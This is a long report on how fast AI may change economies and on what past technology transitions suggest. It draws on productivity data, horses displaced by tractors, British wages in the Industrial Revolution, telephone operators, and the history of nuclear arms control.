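Neither count measures how much people used each technology. An office worker who said in 1984 that he used a computer at work may have used it all day, whereas the average weekly user of generative AI spends about a sixth of their working time using it. AI also didn't require new office machines. The comparison shows that people are adopting AI very quickly, but not that work is changing as quickly.

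### The productivity J-curve

Even heavy use of AI might not raise measured productivity at first, because of the productivity J-curve. Esposito and Zhang cite 2021 work by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, who showed how spending on things statisticians do not count can shift when productivity appears to rise.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce one unit of output a year. For three years, five of them stop producing and work out new procedures for using AI. Their work is valuable, but it doesn't appear in output because the firm doesn't sell it. In the fourth year they return to their old jobs, and the 100 workers together produce 110 units using the new procedures.

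| | Before | Each of years 1 to 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods the firm sells (measured output) | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| New procedures, at the cost of the work | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 100 | 110 |

Measured output falls 5 percent, from 100 to 95, and later rises 15.8 percent to 110. True output stays at 100 and then rises 10 percent to 110. Statisticians would first understate the firm's productivity and then overstate its growth. Both measures start at 100 and end at 110, so the J-curve changes when gains appear in the figures, not their total size.

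The J-curve makes disappointing figures hard to interpret. A firm whose five workers spent three years on procedures that turned out to be useless would also show output of 95, and nobody could tell it apart from the firm in the example until the fourth year. People who expect large gains from AI can therefore cite the J-curve to explain any weak result. But the dip requires many people to be reorganising, and the OECD found that most adopting firms had not started. Hidden investment on the scale of the example is therefore unlikely to explain why gains have been small so far, and the dip may still be ahead.

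### What the productivity figures show

Growth in American output per hour had picked up noticeably, Baily and colleagues noted in a June 2025 working paper, but it was still far below the rates that economists credit to information technology in the late 1990s. In December 2026 the OECD estimated that current AI adoption could raise annual growth in multifactor productivity, its measure of output relative to all inputs, by 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. It described these as potential gains that did not yet fully show in the wider data.

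A rough calculation from the survey of workers gives a similar estimate. If workers put the 2.2 percent of hours they save to equally productive use, output per hour would be about 2.2 percent higher than without AI, or about 0.6 percentage points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT appeared. The real effect is probably smaller, because workers may overestimate the time they save and may not spend all of it on more work. It is large enough to matter over a decade, but normal swings in productivity growth could hide it in a single year.

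Those who expect more point to experiments on particular tasks. In studies listed by Baily and colleagues, an AI assistant made call centre staff 14 percent more productive, and programmers using AI finished a task 56 percent faster. Sceptics point to results for whole firms, such as the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which nine in ten executives said AI had had no effect on productivity or employment at their firm over the previous three years. Both can be true, because speeding up one task adds little when the next person in the process is still busy. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the following three years, just under half a point a year, which is within the OECD's range.

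Building data centres adds to economic growth whether or not anyone uses them productively, and the OECD credits the investment boom with supporting world growth in 2026. A rise in output during the boom is therefore poor evidence that AI is making workers more productive. AI could also be useful without changing the headline growth figure. Baily and colleagues note that past growth includes gains from earlier information technology, which are now fading, and AI has to replace those gains before it can raise growth above the old trend.

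### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is more like a light bulb, a dynamo or a microscope, because the answer determines how long any gain will last. A light bulb brings a one-off gain, and a dynamo is a general-purpose technology. A microscope is what economists call an invention in the method of invention, a tool that makes research itself more efficient.

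Small differences in growth become large over time. If a light bulb adds one percent a year to output for ten years and then nothing, while a microscope adds half a percent a year indefinitely, the light bulb has added about twice as much after ten years. The microscope overtakes it after about twenty years, and its lead keeps growing.

Baily and colleagues tested whether AI is a microscope by looking for signs that it helps researchers observe, analyse, communicate and organise their work. They used patents, companies' calls with investors and the topics people ask chatbots about, and concluded that generative AI is probably both a dynamo and a microscope. They called the evidence "substantial" in 2025 and "suggestive" in the 2026 journal version. "Suggestive" seems right for the evidence that AI is a dynamo, given how few firms have reorganised.

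The case for comparing AI to a microscope has grown stronger since, because AI now proves important theorems and apparently speeds up work at Anthropic. Adoption surveys can't measure this kind of effect. A dynamo has to spread through thousands of firms before it changes an economy, but a microscope can matter a great deal when only a few laboratories have one. The share of American businesses using AI is therefore a good test of the argument from electrification but a poor test of the argument from research.

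### Software as the test case

AI has spread fastest in software, which also has the lightest rules, so software should show what happens when few outside obstacles remain. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) argue that even there the gains are modest. They divide a developer's work into deciding what to build, writing the program, and delivering it, which includes testing it and taking responsibility for its faults. AI has sped up the writing, but the other two parts still need people who understand the program and the business it serves.

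Their best evidence is a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents led to an eightfold rise in the number of lines written, but only 30 percent more releases of finished software. These numbers fit the argument if writing code took 26 percent of a developer's time, which is within the 9 to 61 percent that earlier studies found. Making that part of the job eight times faster would cut the time for the whole job to 77 percent of what it was, allowing 30 percent more releases. Making it instant would raise releases to only 35 percent above the old level.

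Supervision also takes time. In a set of recorded sessions with coding agents, developers saved only 44 percent of the code the agents wrote. When users let agents work without reviewing the results, the code introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. Narayanan and Kapoor caution that the developers had volunteered, so the sessions may not be typical.

In July 2026 the programmer Jarred Sumner described converting Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to another programming language. Bun had about 535,000 lines of code, and the conversion took 11 days with one engineer supervising Claude. The newsletter Engineer's Codex reported in November that GitHub had rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of new code in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of the work, with a team in support, and estimated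 that it would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

Narayanan and Kapoor's model can explain these rewrites. The old version already showed what the program should do, and engineers could check the new version against it. Deciding and delivering took much less effort than usual, so writing the code faster sped up nearly the whole job. The rewrites don't refute the argument, but they show that the 30 percent figure is an average over very different kinds of work. They also ease David's worry about codes that never wear out, because agents can now quickly replace old systems, which are one of the main things holding up complementary investment in banks, hospitals and government offices.

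Narayanan and Kapoor argue less convincingly that the human work of making decisions will never shrink, because whenever AI learns to make one kind of decision, people will move on to harder ones. That may be true, but no improvement in AI could count against it. A better test would be whether releases begin to catch up with lines of code as models improve. The effect on programmers' jobs is a separate question, because cheaper software can also increase demand for it.

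### What the views implied for 2026

In 2026, models became much better, use was wide but light, and there was little reorganisation and only a small gain in productivity, all of which is consistent with transitions taking decades. The spending and the first falls in share prices fit Perez's account, which implied that spending would run far ahead of returns until investors lost confidence, though a real crash has not yet come. If AI is going to shorten the transition, the earliest sign should be faster progress inside AI companies, which is consistent with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has doubled.

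The adoption figures therefore do not help decide between the slow view and the fast view defended by MacAskill and Moorhouse, who also expect most institutions to lag behind the technology. The figures are evidence against the view that capable models would transform ordinary firms within a year or two. The acceleration at Anthropic is some evidence against the slow view's claim that each advance in AI must wait for wide use of the last one. At recent rates, the share of working hours involving AI doubles in a little under three years, while METR's time horizons double in less than four months.

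A sharper test is whether better models speed up adoption, as they should if AI can do much of the reorganising. The share of firms using AI rose by 3.3 percentage points in the six months to mid-May 2026 and by 4.0 points in the next twenty weeks, before the Census Bureau changed its question. That is a modest acceleration, which the early part of any S-curve would produce. A jump in working hours, or a surge of firms replacing their old systems, would be much harder to reconcile with a transition lasting decades.

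## Whether slow transitions are gentler on people

Whether a transition is gentle depends on what happens to particular groups, because employment can recover across a country while the people who lost their jobs do not. People who expect AI to take decades often take comfort from the time this leaves for adjustment. The usual historical support, given in an IMF (2025) overview, is that two hundred years of new technology have not produced ever-rising unemployment. The history of horses shows that a long period of calm can be misleading.

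### Horses before and after the tractor

Steam engines took some work away from horses and gave them more of other kinds. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and three years after the railway opened only one was left, according to *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on LessWrong. But passengers and goods still needed horses to reach the stations. The number of horses working in British transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. London had 11,000 horses in 1800 and 200,000 in 1900, according to The Victorian Web. Crawford's Roots of Progress essay quotes an American census report of 1860 on horses, which noted that railways "tend to increase their number and value".

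Crawford concludes that the change from horses to engines was slow. But Andy Jones, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argued in a 2025 essay that engines improved steadily and then replaced horses suddenly, with 90 percent of American horses disappearing between 1930 and 1950. The census figures in USDA's *Horses and Mules* can be used to check this.

| Year | Horses and mules on US farms (millions) | Average change per year since the previous row |
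|---|---|---|
| 1840 | 4.3 | |
| 1870 | 8.3 | +2 percent |
| 1900 | 21.5 | +3 percent |
| 1920 | 25.2 | +1 percent |
| 1930 | 18.9 | −3 percent |
| 1940 | 13.9 | −3 percent |
| 1950 | 7.6 | −6 percent |
| 1959 | 2.9 | −9 percent |

The number of animals fell 60 percent between 1930 and 1950. Including horses kept in towns would not make Jones's figure of 90 percent correct, because a 90 percent fall to 7.6 million animals would have had to start from at least 76 million, nearly three times as many as the whole country had in 1910. The number did fall by almost 90 percent, but that took from 1920 to 1959.

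The decline was gradual at first and then sped up as tractors took over more tasks. Early tractors could plough but not weed between rows of growing crops. The Farmall, which went on sale in 1924, could do both, and rubber tyres later made tractors useful for hauling. Farmers owned about 246,000 tractors in 1920 and nearly 4.7 million in 1954, according to Southeast AgNet (2026). Even in 1940 most farms had horses or mules and no tractor.

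Jones is right that people could not have predicted the decline from the number of working horses. That number rose for eighty years while engines improved, because each new engine left horses with plenty to do, and it fell once a single machine could do nearly everything horses did. A forecast based on the number at work in 1910 would have been badly wrong.

The slow start did make the decline easier on the animals. Csorba (1959), in *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms*, compared the yearly fall in the number of horses and mules with the number killed at federally inspected slaughterhouses. Slaughter there accounted for 6 percent of the fall in 1940 and 49 percent in 1956. Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, so in the early decades the population probably shrank mainly because farmers bred fewer replacements.

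Economists who reject the comparison with people usually appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that even a worker who is worse at everything should do what they are least bad at. The LessWrong essay gives a counterexample. In a day, a horse can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles, while a tractor can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. To plough an acre, the horse gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling and the tractor gives up 10, so the horse should plough, which frees the tractor to haul 10 more ton-miles. But if that extra hauling earns less than the horse costs to keep, the farmer gets rid of the horse. Comparative advantage guarantees that a worker has something useful to do, but not that it pays enough to live on.

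The essay's author accepted, in a reply to a reader, that the analogy is weaker than it looks. Tractors made hay cheaper but not stables or vets, whereas advanced AI might make most of what people need cheaper. Unlike horses, people can also retrain, own shares in the machines and vote for public support.

### Sixty years of slow wages in Britain

The main evidence that slow change can hurt people comes from Britain in the decades when steam and cotton machinery spread. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (pay adjusted for prices) rose only 12 percent. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. He named this long lag in wages after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in the 1840s.

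| Period | Output per worker, growth a year | Real wage, growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26 percent | 0.39 percent |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63 percent | 0.00 percent |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12 percent | 0.86 percent |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03 percent | 1.61 percent |

All of this was slow by modern standards, but someone who started work at 15 in 1780 would have been 75 when wages began to keep pace with output. The gains that did not go to wages went to profits, whose share of national income rose from about 20 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 40 percent in the middle of the nineteenth, while labour's share fell from about 60 percent to about half.

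Allen attributes the lag in wages to a shortage of capital. New machines and the towns that grew up around them raised the demand for investment, which pushed the return on it from about 10 percent a year to more than 20. Most saving came out of property income, so investment could grow only as profits did. By about 1850 the stock of capital had caught up with the technology, and from then on higher productivity raised wages too. Population growth made the shortage worse. When Allen ran his model without population growth, the lag almost disappeared.

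The economic historian Gregory Clark calculates that wages grew faster than the standard series shows and national income grew more slowly, which would make workers the main winners of the Industrial Revolution. Allen replies that Clark's faster wages come from a new price index, some parts of which are worse than those they replaced, and that even this index shows a pause in wage growth, though a smaller one. Clark's income figures rely on rents from new leases. Prices were rising around 1800, so new leases cost more than old ones, and the figures therefore overstate national income at the start and understate its later growth.

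Allen makes a stronger case that the pause happened than he does for its cause. He reports that his model fits Clark's data almost as well once he resets its parameters, so the fit is weak evidence for either version of the history. Other historians blame bad harvests, the wars with France and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. If they are right, technology contributed less to the pause, and a country with cheap food might have avoided much of it.

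Wages also leave out some of the harm to workers. Vickers and Ziebarth point out in *Lessons for Today from Past Periods of Rapid Technological Change* (2019) that workers got what gains they had by working longer hours, often in dangerous mills, and by living in towns with higher death rates. They cite research that attributes about a third of the extra deaths in nineteenth-century British towns to coal smoke.

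### Telephone operators

A transition that takes decades across a country can take minutes in a single town. In 1920 operators still connected most American calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. About 4 percent of young, white, American-born working women had this job. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began introducing dial telephones and mechanical switches in 1919. Dial telephones made up 32 percent of its total by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940, but the last exchange did not change over until 1978. Each exchange took two or three years to prepare and then changed over in a few minutes. Lawrence, Massachusetts, changed over in December 1924, and Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, in March 1939.

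Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to measure how the machines affected people. They took the dates from AT&T's archives and local newspapers, and focused on 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, because cities of that size usually changed over all at once. By 1940, 261 of them had done so. They compared young women's work in these 261 cities before and after the change, using the other cities to estimate what would have happened anyway. The number of women aged 16 to 25 who worked as operators fell immediately by 50 to 80 percent.

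Existing operators were harder to trace because most women changed their names when they married. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared each operator with working women of similar age and background in the same neighbourhood, and with operators in cities that had not automated. Ten years later, operators whose exchanges had automated were less likely to be working, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Older operators were especially likely to have left work.

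Young women who reached working age after the change did much better. They were as likely to have jobs as before, mostly as typists and secretaries or in lower-paid work such as serving food, and Feigenbaum and Gross found no sign that young women's wages had fallen much. Most of the new secretarial jobs were in industries that had not employed secretaries before. The recovery depended on other employers wanting to hire, and it was weaker in manufacturing towns and during the Great Depression.

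The national pace therefore protected the next generation more than the women already working as operators. According to AT&T's memos, operator turnover was as high as 40 percent a year. At that rate, a company that stopped hiring permanent staff when it began to prepare an exchange would have lost 64 percent of its operators in two years and 78 percent in three. AT&T's engineers expected to cut 80 percent in large cities. Temporary staff could have kept the calls going. But most of the turnover was probably among recent recruits, so even a careful company would have had to find other work for the women who had made operating a career.

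### Computers, and AI so far

Computers spread through thousands of firms over several decades, with nothing as abrupt as a dial changeover. Esposito and Zhang found that American firms in their first year added an average of 2.78 million jobs a year between 1982 and 1998, while older firms lost a net 0.96 million. A firm in its first year can only add jobs, so the contrast is less striking than it sounds.

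Their comparison of 84 industries gives more evidence about technology. They rated each industry by how far inventors had patented ways of automating its workers' tasks. By 1982, established firms in industries rated one standard deviation above average had lost jobs equal to about 5 percent of the industry's 1978 workforce, relative to the average industry, and new firms had made up less than a fifth of the loss. By 1998 the gap at established firms was about 9 percent, and new firms had made up about 6 percentage points of it. The early loss is statistically clear, but the later estimates are so uncertain that the true figures could be zero. On this evidence the losses came first, and new firms may never have made up for them in the industries that lost most.

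The best argument for slow change is a simulation in the same paper. Esposito and Zhang modelled an economy in which AI becomes 50 percent more efficient. Firms then need fewer hours of work for each thing they sell, but finding more customers and developing new products takes time. If the gain comes all at once, firms cut hours before sales can grow, but if it is spread over seven years, growing sales and new products absorb nearly all the hours saved.

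| | Gain arrives at once | Gain spreads over seven years |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in paid hours | 4.6 percent | 0.23 percent |
| Early fall in real wages | 9.2 percent | 0.1 percent |
| Time until paid hours recover | About 3 years | Nearly 7 years |

The model supports the idea that slow change is easier on the economy as a whole, but it cannot show whether it is easier on everyone. It has a single household, which does all the work and owns all the firms, so one person cannot lose a career while another starts one. A shift of income from wages to profits makes nobody poorer, because the household receives both. The model would have missed the harm to telephone operators and most of the harm that Allen describes.

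AI has had no clear effect on industry payrolls yet. Esposito and Zhang compared 72 industries from the end of 2022 to the first quarter of 2026. Industries where AI could do more of the work had not lost significantly more jobs at existing workplaces or added significantly more at new ones. They acknowledge that their model predicts this result if AI's gains are spreading over about seven years, but that they would also see it if AI had no effect. The result is evidence against a large, sudden shock.

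The signs are worse for young workers. Esposito and Zhang cite Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues, who found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 percent relative to less exposed occupations. By August 2026 the data company Revelio Labs put the gap at 20 percent for the youngest workers and 7 percent for workers of all ages. But the evidence is mixed, as a Danish study found almost no effect on earnings or hours two years after people began using AI.

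When AT&T closed its telephone switchboards, it hurt the women working at them. If the American figures are right, AI is reversing that pattern. Firms that adopt AI gradually can keep their staff and hire fewer beginners, much as farmers kept their old horses and bred fewer foals. This is gentler on people who already have jobs but harder on those looking for their first, whose prospects then depend on how soon new kinds of work appear.

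### What eased transitions, and when it arrived

Schools, factory laws and insurance all softened past transitions, but most of them arrived late. The table gives the dates.

| Measure | Date | The change it softened |
|---|---|---|
| Poor relief in England | 1601 | Cotton mills, from 1771 |
| Factory Act with paid inspectors, Britain | 1833 | Cotton mills, from 1771 |
| Ten Hours Act, Britain | 1847 | Cotton mills, from 1771 |
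| Spread of public high schools, US | About 1910 to 1940 | Electric factories, office work and dial telephones, mainly in the 1920s and 1930s |
| Unemployment insurance, Britain | 1911 | Decline of older industries, from the 1920s |
| Unemployment insurance, US | 1935 | Dial telephones, from 1919 |

High schools are the best example of preparation. About 9 percent of young Americans graduated from them in 1910 and about half did in 1940, a spread that the economists Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz call the high school movement. American women born in 1890 had a little over eight years of schooling on average, and those born in 1925 had nearly eleven, according to Goldin and Katz's figures, cited by Feigenbaum and Gross. Telephone companies wanted operators who could write clearly, do sums quickly and stay polite. Offices wanted much the same from typists, so a young woman with those skills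 could work in an office instead.

The spread of high schools, like that of electric factories, was preparation without foresight. It still meets the test of a period used well, since nobody could have given a generation four more years of schooling after the switchboards closed. But it did little for the operators already at work, most of whom had left school years earlier. Older workers need a different kind of preparation.

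Factory laws mostly responded to harm that had already been done. Parliament first limited the hours of apprentices in cotton mills in 1802, but it provided no effective way to enforce the law. It did not create paid inspectors, bar children under nine from most textile mills or limit the hours of older children until 1833, 62 years after Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered mill. Vickers and Ziebarth quote testimony, published in 1837, about machines that stripped the skin and muscle from workers' hands. The Ten Hours Act, which protected women and teenagers, passed in 1847, when wages were already rising. By the test this report uses, Parliament wasted the three decades after 1802, because it knew of the danger and inspectors required no new technology.

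Unemployment insurance also came after the people who first needed it. An operator who lost her job in Lawrence in 1924 had no state insurance to claim. When Lowell changed over in 1939, the Massachusetts scheme was barely a year old. England had an older form of protection in its poor relief, which Vickers and Ziebarth trace to the need to help people after bad harvests. It also supported people who lost their jobs to machines, but Parliament made it much harsher in 1834, while wages were still lagging behind output.

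Vickers and Ziebarth distinguish laws that governments pass in response to a technology from older programmes that respond automatically because people already qualify for them. Their modern example is American disability insurance, which Congress created in the 1950s for people too ill to work. It later became one of the country's largest responses to the loss of factory jobs, although no one had designed it for that. Such programmes work without anyone having to predict which jobs will go, which supports Hanson's advice to set up insurance against mass job losses in advance. But disability insurance pays only people who can show a lasting disability, so a healthy worker whose factory had closed could get nothing from it.

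## Which past transitions the present resembles

The histories of horses, mill workers and telephone operators suggest different futures for people whose work AI can do. The transitions people cite when they argue about AI's speed also suggest different timelines. Someone who compares AI with electricity expects decades of adjustment, while someone who compares it with the atomic bomb expects a few years and unprepared governments. Such comparisons help only if they lead to predictions that could turn out wrong.

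### Choosing a comparison fairly

The claim that AI is like electricity can't be tested unless it names a shared feature, such as whether firms have to redesign their work before they gain much from AI, as factory owners did with electric motors. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of early nuclear diplomacy, lists five features that make nuclear technology a useful guide to AI, including rivalry between states and fast-moving science, and seven ways in which the two differ. Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that theirs is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. They therefore advise readers to learn more from how people reasoned at the time than from how events ended.

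Some useful technologies have stayed under control for a long time. China kept the making of silk to itself for many centuries, and eighty years after the first atomic bomb only nine countries have one. People who think such control is impossible often cite the printing press, which Catholic rulers failed to censor effectively, and textile machinery, which Britain restricted from export until 1843 while smugglers carried the designs abroad. A likely reason for the difference is that silk needed silkworms and bombs need enriched uranium, whereas a skilled craftsman with a good drawing could build a press or a loom.

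Lists of past technologies usually leave out the failures. The 45-year average adoption lag comes from fifteen technologies that all spread widely, so it measures how long successful technologies took to be adopted, not how likely a new one is to succeed. Zaidi and Dafoe note that in 1945 and 1946 many people expected atomic energy to bring cheap electricity, new medicines and better farming. Atomic energy did bring great changes, but not cheap power. Some uses of AI will probably disappoint in the same way, even if others have large effects.

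### How the starting date changes the answer

Masoud Makrehchi, an engineer at Ontario Tech University, calls AI the fastest-spreading technology in history. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025), he says the internet took about 25 years to reach half the world's people, while generative AI took one to two years to reach hundreds of millions. These are different levels of adoption, since 400 million people are only about 5 percent of the world. The internet had roughly 400 million users by 2000, so the table compares how long each technology took to reach several hundred million users.

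| Technology and starting date | Years to several hundred million users |
|---|---|
| Internet, from the first link of ARPANET, the American research network it grew out of (1969) | 31 |
| Internet, from its commercial opening (1995) | 5 |
| AI, from the Dartmouth workshop that gave the field its name (1956) | 68 |
| AI, from AlexNet (2012) | 12 |
| AI, from ChatGPT (2022) | About 2 |

A fair comparison of how fast AI and the internet spread counts from the same kind of event for both. Counting from the first mass-market product, AI took 2 years and the internet took 5, so AI spread two or three times as fast. Counting from the first research, AI took 68 years and the internet took 31, so AI took more than twice as long. Mixing the starting points can make AI look much faster (2 years against 31) or much slower (68 against 5). As with the workplace surveys, the product dates suit questions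 about take-up, and the research dates suit questions about how much warning people had.

### Electricity, industry, the internet and printing

If AI follows the pattern of electricity, we should expect large gains after several decades, plenty of warning, and job losses in particular trades. Good schools and public power networks would then be the most useful preparation. But AI already departs from this pattern because it runs on devices people own and can do some of the redesign it makes necessary.

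Even if AI spread only as fast as electricity did, the change would not be slow for the people living through it. In 2025 the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, published an essay about two imaginary Americans. A man born in 1865 grows up behind a mule-drawn plough and dies in 1945 in a world of electric light, cars and atomic bombs. A woman born in 1945 sees plenty of change before she dies in 2025, but she has known cars, office work and mass media all her life. The essay's measure of change comes from the historian Fernand Braudel, who distinguished short-term events and medium-term cycles from the slow-moving habits of work, trade and family. By that measure, R Street concluded that AI had not yet changed society's deeper structure. Generative AI is used in 6 percent of American working hours, which is consistent with that conclusion.

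If AI follows the Industrial Revolution, output will grow long before wages do, and the first generation of workers will suffer most of the harm. Relief for the unemployed and inspectors with real powers would help most if they were in place early. AI has reached workers much faster than steam did. As R Street points out, an English labourer born in 1760 could still have been digging ditches when he died in 1820. Allen attributes the lag in British wages to a shortage of capital, whereas investors have put money into AI very freely. The lag could therefore be shorter this time, but only if the new machines raise the demand for workers, as Victorian ones eventually did.

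If AI resembles the internet, we would expect quick adoption, little warning of specific harms, and losses concentrated in industries such as newspapers and shops. R Street concludes from the internet's history that governments should regulate lightly at first. It notes that the American and eurozone economies were about the same size in the mid-1990s and that the American one is now nearly twice as large, which it attributes partly to Washington leaving the early internet alone. But this compares only two economies, whose populations and currencies also changed. R Street's better argument concerns a 2021 congressional hearing about social media algorithms. Every word of the hearing's title was in a 1950 dictionary, but even a well-informed person in 1995 would have struggled to see what the hearing was about, so detailed rules written then would probably have missed the problem. The internet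 is a weaker guide to AI agents, because they carry out work themselves, while the early internet mostly connected people who did the work.

Printing changed what people believed long before it changed how most of them lived. Johannes Gutenberg finished printing his Bible in Mainz around 1455. Martin Luther began his protest against the Church in 1517, and printers spread it across Germany. Rome did not issue its general list of banned books until 1559, and England did not pass its first copyright law until 1710. R Street observes that a German farmer born in 1500 could have lived through the Reformation without changing his daily routine. Much of the harm fell on people caught up in religious conflict, who may never have owned a book. No one in 1455 could have prepared for Luther, but it would have helped if more people had been able to read and judge a pamphlet for themselves, whatever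 the printers produced.

If printing is the right guide, disputes over truth and authority should come well before large gains in output. But AI production is more concentrated than printing was. Makrehchi finds that in each computing revolution, many people came to use the technology while a few companies dominated its production. A government can therefore regulate a handful of AI developers, whereas a sixteenth-century ruler who closed one press could not stop a printer in the next town. Models that anyone can download make regulation harder, because people can keep using their copies after the developer changes its policy.

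### The bomb and an accurate warning

Nuclear weapons are the case least like slow diffusion. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium atoms could split. Less than seven years later, in August 1945, the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. One government paid for the bomb, and its impact didn't depend on finding customers or on firms reorganising. Two explosions were enough to change how every large state planned for war.

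Many scientists had seen the danger. The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that teams in several countries knew in advance that the technology might have tremendous implications. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks on controlling it. On 11 June 1945 seven scientists on the project in Chicago, chaired by James Franck, argued in the secret *Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes et al., 1945) that neither secrecy nor control of uranium would protect the United States for more than a few years, because foreign scientists knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union almost certainly had ore. They proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations, and then seeking an agreement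 to ration uranium.

The Franck Report, written by Manhattan Project scientists in June 1945, estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, was much more confident in the American lead, and in 1948 he dismissed the Soviet challenge as "an oxcart-versus-automobile situation". Soviet scientists, with some help from spies, tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

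The warning came eight weeks before Hiroshima, and officials handled it badly. Franck took it to Washington, where an aide falsely told him that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, was out of town, according to the Nuclear Museum. The physicist Arthur Compton attached a note criticising Franck's committee for ignoring the lives the bomb might save. The government's scientific advisers doubted that any demonstration would make Japan surrender, and on 21 June the committee advising on the bomb's use agreed, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Because the project was secret, Franck and his colleagues could not take their case to the public.

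### Why control failed in 1946

After Hiroshima, governments briefly took radical ideas seriously. In March 1946 a group of American experts including J. Robert Oppenheimer proposed that a United Nations authority should own the world's uranium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb, because they thought inspections alone would not be enough. They also wanted to spread the plants among several countries, so that no state would have a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

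President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress accepted him. Baruch added swift punishment for violators and removed the Security Council veto on atomic matters. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN's atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). Five days later the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would keep the veto, leave each state to punish its own violators, and require the destruction of all atomic weapons within three months of taking effect. That December, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which amounted to a veto.

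Each side wanted the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required Soviet officials to disclose their uranium resources at the start, while the United States kept its atomic bombs until a later stage. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs almost at once. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown foreigners more of the Soviet Union than Stalin would accept.

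Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each probably enough on their own. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb, and many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they saw little reason to trade it away. Better-run negotiations would probably not have changed the result. The historian Vladislav Zubok speculates that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. The historian Shane Maddock treats Baruch's plan as propaganda from the start.

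This makes it hard to call those years wasted. People foresaw the need for control, but they probably could not have built the trust it required. Roosevelt and Churchill could have followed Bohr's easier advice to tell the Soviet government about the bomb early, though Soviet spies had already told Stalin a good deal.

### Why control partly worked after 1968

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, required much less of the strongest states. The five countries that had already tested a nuclear bomb could keep their weapons. All other members promised not to build any and to let in inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology and a loosely worded promise that the five would negotiate towards disarmament.

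By the mid-1960s the superpowers shared some fears. Neither wanted West Germany to have its own bomb, and China's first test in October 1964 surprised them both. Between 1964 and 1966 they reached an understanding that denied West Germany an independent nuclear force, which CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) credits with opening the way to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The historian Jonathan Hunt writes in *The Nuclear Club* that most countries gained something from the treaty. Small states wanted their stronger neighbours to stay without nuclear weapons, and allies of the superpowers kept their protection. Even with these advantages, the treaty took almost ten years to finish after Ireland's first proposal at the UN in September 1958.

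Far fewer countries have nuclear weapons than people once feared. In 1963 President Kennedy thought that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, and nine have them today. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, sets out the main objection to crediting the treaty, which is that the countries that signed were those that didn't want a bomb. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* counts thirteen statistical studies, with conflicting results.

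Inspectors have also missed a great deal. In 1991, after the Gulf War, coalition forces found that Iraq, a member of the treaty, had a complete bomb design and about 36 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, more than the 25 kilograms the agency counts as enough for a bomb. The agency then won stronger inspection powers. CSIS concludes that the treaty made secret programmes harder to run and easier to stop. That seems fair, since no country has made a bomb while under the treaty's inspections, and North Korea left the treaty before its first test in 2006.

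The treaty did much less to limit the weapons of the countries that already had them. The nine nuclear states held 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), and New START, which limited American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. In May, a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without agreement for the third time in a row, with the United States and Iran accusing each other of breaking international rules, as AP reported in *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026). Hunt describes a further harm: the United States and its partners have enforced the ban with sanctions, sabotage, assassinations and war, mostly in poorer countries.

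### What the nuclear comparison predicts for AI

If AI resembles nuclear weapons, its most dangerous effects could arrive within a few years of a breakthrough. Insiders would see them coming first, and people with no say in the decisions would suffer much of the harm. Nuclear history supports preparing limited agreements that serve rival governments' own interests, rather than waiting for them to trust each other. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) similarly suggests that, for superintelligent AI, partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single monopoly.

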